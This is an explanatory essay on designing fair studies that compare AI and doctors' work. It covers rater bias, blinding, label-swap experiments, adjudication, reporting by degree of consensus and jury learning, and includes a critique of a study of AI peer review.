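If most experts are biased in the same direction, no method of weighting their ratings or routing items among them can correct the bias. So a hospital that wants to know whether an AI writes discharge letters as well as its doctors do has to think about fairness before it collects any ratings. A "fair" study can mean at least three things.

| Meaning of fairness | What it requires | How a study can fail |
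|---|---|---|
| Same standard | Raters judge human and AI letters by the same criteria | They forgive a colleague's omission but not an AI's |
| Weight by competence | A rater's influence depends on tested accuracy | The most senior doctor decides, or dissenters lose influence |
| Minority hearing | Someone examines judgements that most raters reject, in case they are right | The hospital keeps only the majority verdict |

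### When competence weights silence a minority

Suppose most of a hospital's doctors accept letters that leave out rare side effects, and a minority reject them. The hospital tests everyone on 20 letters, using an answer key that the majority wrote. A typical doctor in the majority gets 19 right. A typical doctor in the minority makes the same mistake and also rejects four letters for leaving out a rare side effect, so she scores 15.

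With log-odds weights, each majority doctor's vote now counts 2.94 and each minority doctor's 1.10. If three minority doctors disagree with two majority doctors about a letter, the three win a plain vote but lose the weighted vote 3.3 to 5.9. The hospital meant to reward competence, but it has also settled the dispute about side effects without anyone discussing it. It could avoid this by testing doctors only on facts that both sides accept, such as doses.

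Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated a similar conflict. A fifth of their 150 raters belonged to a minority that held different opinions on some of the 500 items, and each item got five ratings. As the share of divisive items rose, five standard methods, including majority vote and the Dawid–Skene algorithm, estimated the minority's opinions less accurately. The researchers' own method estimates a separate correct answer for each group and lowers a rater's reliability score only when the rater departs from their own group's answer. Its reliability estimates correlated at 0.81 with the raters' true reliability, compared with 0.58 for the most similar standard method.

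The method requires knowing who belongs to which group. It would also treat doctors who share an outdated rule about kidney doses as a group with its own right answer, so it suits disagreements about standards much better than disagreements about facts.

### Hiding the source

*Blinding* means hiding from raters whether a human or an AI produced the work. It is the simplest way to get them to apply the same standard, but it fails if they can tell anyway.

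Some people can tell AI writing from human writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to sort articles into the two kinds. Five of them often used language models for writing or editing. Over 300 articles, the majority verdict of these five was wrong only once, although the researchers had paraphrased some of the AI articles or instructed the AI to sound human. The freelancers got no training or feedback, and looked for formulaic structure and words that AI overuses, such as "crucial". One of the five did well on older models but recognised only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none of those it had been instructed to make sound human.

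Specialists without this experience may do much worse. In *Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026), eight urologists read 60 abstracts, made up of the published abstract and three AI versions for each of 15 studies. They recognised 49.3% of the AI abstracts and mistook 37.6% of the human ones for AI. Random guessing would have labelled both kinds as AI at about the same rate, so the urologists may have picked up a weak signal.

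The effect of raters' suspicions on scores depends on the gap between how often they suspect AI texts of being AI-written and how often they suspect human texts. If a rater takes half a point off each text she suspects, as she would if it were labeled as AI, AI texts lose an average of half a point times that gap relative to human texts.

| Raters | Called AI text "AI" | Called human text "AI" | Resulting bias against AI |
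|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent users of language models (first 60 articles) | 92.7% | 3.3% | 0.45 points |
| Other freelancers (same articles) | 56.7% | about 52% | 0.02 points |
| Urologists | 49.3% | 37.6% | 0.06 points |

Blinding would remove most of the label effect for the urologists but almost none of it for the frequent users. Even among the urologists, it would not work equally well for every AI. They judged 40.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's abstracts to be AI-written, hardly more than the share of human abstracts they judged that way. For GPT-5.5, whose abstracts contained about twice as many numbers as the others, the figure was 56.8%. A comparison between the two models could therefore be biased even if nobody mentioned AI.

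Neither study shows how common good detectors are. Russell and colleagues found one by chance and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. In the other study, seven of the eight urologists were still in training. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices. Seventeen concluded that people can't reliably recognise AI work, and six concluded that they can. His statistical test probably understates the exceptions because it uses the number of raters as the sample size. As a result, two raters of personal statements who were right 97% and 99% of the time do not count as better than chance.

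A hospital should therefore test whether its own raters can tell which letters an AI wrote. It should use a separate set of letters, since a doctor's guess about a letter she has just rated may depend on her rating. Asking her how sure she is won't help much, because the urologists' confidence did not predict their accuracy. Excluding everyone who recognises AI writing would protect the blinding, but it might remove the people who know best what kinds of mistakes an AI makes.

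### Crossing the labels

The hospital can also run a label-swap experiment on both human and AI letters. Every rater sees all four combinations of text and label, but never the same letter twice. Suppose the average scores are these:

| | Human label | AI label | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 7.0 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| AI text | 7.2 | 6.7 | −0.5 |
| AI text's lead | +0.2 | +0.2 | |

In an open comparison, each text carries its true label, so the AI's text scores 6.7 against 7.0 and appears 0.3 points worse. When both texts carry the same label, however, the AI's text scores 0.2 points higher. The open result combines this lead with the label effect of −0.5 points: 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. A hospital that knows the label effect can subtract it from the open result to recover the 0.2-point lead.

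Subtraction works here because the AI label lowers both texts' scores by the same amount. If the human text had scored 6.9 under the AI label instead of 6.5, the AI text would trail by 0.2 under that label and lead by 0.2 under the other. Raters might produce this pattern if they looked for typical AI errors only after seeing an AI label, and found them only in the AI's text. The hospital should then report all four scores, since no single correction would be right for both texts.

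A correction can also mislead when it is taken from another study. Measured label effects differ between professions, and even between two experiments with the same X-rays, so a half-point penalty among radiologists is weak evidence about cardiologists. The hospital also should not add half a point to every individual rating, because half the doctors could be taking off a full point and the rest nothing, and the correction would then be wrong for all of them.

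Sometimes raters' bias for or against AI is part of what a study needs to measure, so the ratings should not be corrected for it. If the aim is to learn how much patients will trust letters they know an AI wrote, the right measure is their ratings of letters truthfully labeled as AI-written.

### What false labels cost

Crossing the labels means lying to raters about who wrote half of what they read. Some may resent the deception, having agreed to give an honest professional opinion. A doctor could be embarrassed to learn that the "AI letter" she ridiculed was a colleague's. If the hospital puts a real doctor's name on a poor AI letter, that doctor's reputation could suffer. Staff who find out that labels can be false may also doubt the labels on real letters, which might affect how carefully they check a dose.

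The hospital can reduce these problems by using invented names, keeping the study apart from patient care, and telling raters the truth afterwards. It can also ask them beforehand to accept that some information may be false, although this warning might make them ignore the labels and so hide the effect.

A study can often measure the effect of labels without lying to raters, by showing one group true labels and another group none. If the AI trails by 0.3 points with labels and leads by 0.2 without them, the labels account for the 0.5-point difference. This works only if the second group can't recognise AI writing. False labels help least when raters can recognise it, because those raters are also unlikely to believe a label that says a human wrote an AI's text. The main advantage of false labels is that they show whether a label affects human and AI texts differently.

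### Recording the expert's answer first

To keep an AI's answer from anchoring an expert, a study can record her answer first and combine the two by a fixed rule.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested such a rule, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI judge the case independently.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides, without having seen any AI advice.

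They applied the rule to more than 41,000 existing judgements in ten datasets, on subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopy and faked videos. In every dataset, the rule was 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points more accurate than letting one person decide after seeing the AI's answer.

The gain came from cases in which the person and the AI at first disagreed:

| Who makes the final choice | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
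|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the AI's answer | 34% | 80% |
| A second person, without advice | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's answer mostly kept their own, which protected them from the AI's mistakes but also made them reject most of its good corrections. The AI was right in about three-fifths of the disagreements, so the second person was right more often, in about 62% of them compared with 52%.

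The comparison somewhat favours the tree, which needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Two people who both saw the AI's advice might also do better than one.

The tree always gives the same verdict as a majority vote of two people and the AI, but it needs the second person only when the first person and the AI disagree. Like any unweighted vote, it counts less accurate judges as much as more accurate ones. In one dataset, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. If their errors were independent, the tree would be right only about 69% of the time. Three versions of AI advice with explanations beat the tree on this task. A hospital that knows how accurate each judge is should use weighted votes instead.

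An expert who is rating an AI can write down her own diagnosis, or the points a letter must cover, before she reads the AI's version. She may then become attached to her own answer and mark down a better one, so a colleague who doesn't know which answer is whose could make the comparison instead.

### Planting cases with known answers

Test letters with known errors are more useful if the hospital puts the same errors in letters labeled "AI" and letters labeled "doctor". If doctors catch a wrong dose in 80% of "AI" letters but only 60% of "doctor" letters, they are applying different standards, and the problem may be too little scrutiny of their colleagues. The hospital should also include correct letters, because otherwise a doctor who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

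Planted cases measure an individual's accuracy only roughly. A doctor who judges 16 of 20 correctly has an estimated accuracy of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Twenty cases are enough to identify someone who is guessing, but hardly enough to rank two good doctors. The correct answers must also come from evidence, such as a laboratory result or a deliberately altered dose. If they come from a senior colleague's opinion, the test measures agreement with that colleague.

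Forum AI, a company that builds automated judges of AI answers, tests candidates for its expert role on both ambiguous cases and cases with existing scores, according to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026). The company assesses how thoroughly candidates reason rather than whether their answers match its own. This gives a candidate with an unusual but well-argued view a better chance, although assessors may find the reasoning more convincing when they agree with the conclusion.

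### Adjudication and conformity

In many studies, another expert settles disagreements between raters, which researchers call *adjudication*. At Forum AI, a senior expert decides individual cases. If disagreements recur, the company rewrites the instructions, since the wording may be unclear. If experts disagree for deeper reasons, a larger group considers the case and votes if it can't reach a consensus.

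A senior doctor who settles a dispute by looking up the correct dose can fix a real mistake, because she adds evidence that neither rater had. But if she only gives her own opinion, she adds one vote that overrules the others. Raters who lose several disputes may also learn her preferences and start rating to match them, which would raise agreement even if accuracy did not improve. Goldfarb and colleagues report alphas of 0.69 to 0.83 for experts who applied the finished standards to new cases, but these values could reflect either better judgement or greater conformity.

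To limit this pull, the hospital can collect all ratings before any discussion and keep the originals. It can hide the raters' names and ranks from the adjudicator and ask her to state the evidence for each decision. She should also review some cases where all the raters agreed, to look for shared mistakes.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, argue that researchers should treat an adjudicator's verdict as one more expert's opinion. If two doctors disagree and a third sides with one of them, the vote is two to one, and a different third doctor might have reversed the result. If researchers record only the final answer, this case looks as certain as a unanimous one.

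### Reporting results by degree of consensus

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for cases with different levels of agreement. Suppose five radiologists split three to two on an X-ray. A sixth who votes with the majority at the same rate as those five will match it 60% of the time, while a coin toss will match it 50% of the time. On such cases, an expert scores only slightly better than chance, so a weak AI can look as good as the expert.

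The researchers compared three radiologists and several AI models with the majority verdict of five other radiologists on 500 chest X-rays. These are the results for Google's Gemini 3.0 when the question was whether the X-ray showed a medical device, such as a tube:

| How the five radiologists voted | X-rays | Gemini's accuracy | Average accuracy of the three radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 62% | 67% |
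| 4 to 1 | 105 | 77% | 90% |
| Unanimous | 345 | 72% | 98% |
| All | 500 | 72% | 93% |

Gemini was only 5 points behind the radiologists on the most disputed X-rays, but 26 points behind on the unanimous ones. A study that happened to include mostly disputed cases could have made the AI look nearly as good as an expert.

Dividing the cases into groups can also leave very few in each. Gemini and the radiologists scored almost the same overall at detecting an enlarged heart (0.66 and 0.68 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms). On the unanimous X-rays, they scored 0.35 and 0.70. But only about six of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a few patients could have produced most of that gap. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting each group's size and its share of positive cases, which lets readers notice such problems.

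Even a unanimous panel can be wrong, so the hospital should also check some unanimous verdicts against other evidence.

### A worked critique: 45 scientists and AI peer review

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The researchers divided the published peer reviews into separate criticisms and had three AI models review the same manuscripts. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 human and AI criticisms, judging whether each was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

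On average, 60.0% of the criticisms by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed all three tests, compared with 48.2% of those by the human reviewer whom the raters chose as the paper's best (p = 0.009). GPT-5.2's criticisms were less often correct (86.2% against 92.3%), but the correct ones were more often significant.

The raters knew which reviews came from an AI. Their rating sheet listed "AI Reviewer 1", "AI Reviewer 2" and "AI Reviewer 3", and each AI criticism had the same format, a claim followed by quotations and comments. GPT-5.2's real lead was larger than measured if the scientists marked AI work down, as many raters do, and smaller if its thorough format impressed them. We can't tell which happened because the study didn't swap or remove the labels on any reviews.

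Human and AI reviewers also had different tasks. The researchers told the AIs to give at most five criticisms, to include only significant ones and to support each with detailed evidence, and warned them that experts would check their claims. In effect, this told the AIs how their criticisms would be rated. The human reviewers had written for editors and authors, who may also want to hear about typing errors, and averaged 8.8 criticisms per review compared with the AIs' 4.2. The main result is the share of criticisms that were good, which a reviewer can raise by leaving out minor points. The limit of five could therefore have helped the AIs, although Kim and colleagues regard it as stricter for them. Counting good criticisms instead reverses the result, with 544 fully positive ratings for the best human reviewers and 259 for GPT-5.2.

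The raters were well chosen in one respect, since each was a scientist working in the paper's field. But they decided for themselves which papers they were qualified to judge, and they had no training session or practice cases. Including some criticisms with known errors would have shown which raters could recognise a wrong one.

Two scientists rated the same 908 criticisms and agreed on whether they were correct 85.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which was 0.82, because kappa can be low when nearly every item gets the same rating. But assuming the two scientists were equally strict on average, when one called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only a little over a third of the time. The ratings are therefore much better evidence that most criticisms are correct than of which ones are incorrect.

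When two scientists rated a paper, the researchers kept both sets of ratings instead of forcing a consensus, which preserved some minority judgements. But the raters for each paper came from its own field and may share that field's habits. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing details that outsiders would need to repeat the analysis. The scientist who rated this comment called it irrelevant because the laboratory CERN keeps such details internally. Kim and colleagues count the comment as an example of AI not knowing a field's norms. It could also be a fair criticism of the norm, and a statistician or a physicist from outside CERN might have rated it differently.

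The study gives good evidence that scientists find many AI criticisms valuable, but weaker evidence that GPT-5.2 reviews papers better than the best human. To test the second claim, researchers could ask the model and the human for their five most important points each, put all the points into the same format, and hide who wrote them.

### Choosing whose view counts

Even a well-designed study can end with competent experts who hold different standards, as the three psychiatrists did. A majority vote then gives the decision to whichever group has more members on the panel, often without anyone having chosen that group. *Jury learning*, a method that Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Jury Learning*, makes the choice explicit. It works like this:

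1. Collect ratings from many people, along with facts about them, such as their profession or background.
2. Train a model to predict how each individual would rate a new case.
3. Decide who should sit on the jury, for example six women and six men.
4. Draw jurors at random from the people who fit each seat, and predict their ratings.
5. Repeat the draw many times and combine the results into a verdict.

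The user can see how each juror would probably vote. The system can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict, which shows how much the verdict depends on who is on the jury.

Gordon and colleagues tested the method on offensive online comments. They asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. Non-White people had 2.9 times as much representation on these juries as in the original dataset, and the juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everyone.

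A hospital could use the same idea to give four seats to psychiatrists who put safety first and two to those who put engagement first. But it would need many more than three psychiatrists, or the model couldn't separate an outlook from one person's habits. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) says such models can handle thousands of raters with few ratings each, whereas expert panels usually have few raters. A newer model in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) predicts ratings at least as well as jury learning and trains about twice as fast, but someone still has to assign the seats.

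This method predicts how each juror would judge a new case, so the real people never see the case and can't change their minds about it. Choosing a different jury also can't correct a factual mistake that everyone in the dataset shares.

Gordon and colleagues assume a well-intentioned user. A company could instead try different juries until one approved its chatbot, so it should publish the jury's composition and the reasons for it before seeing any verdicts.
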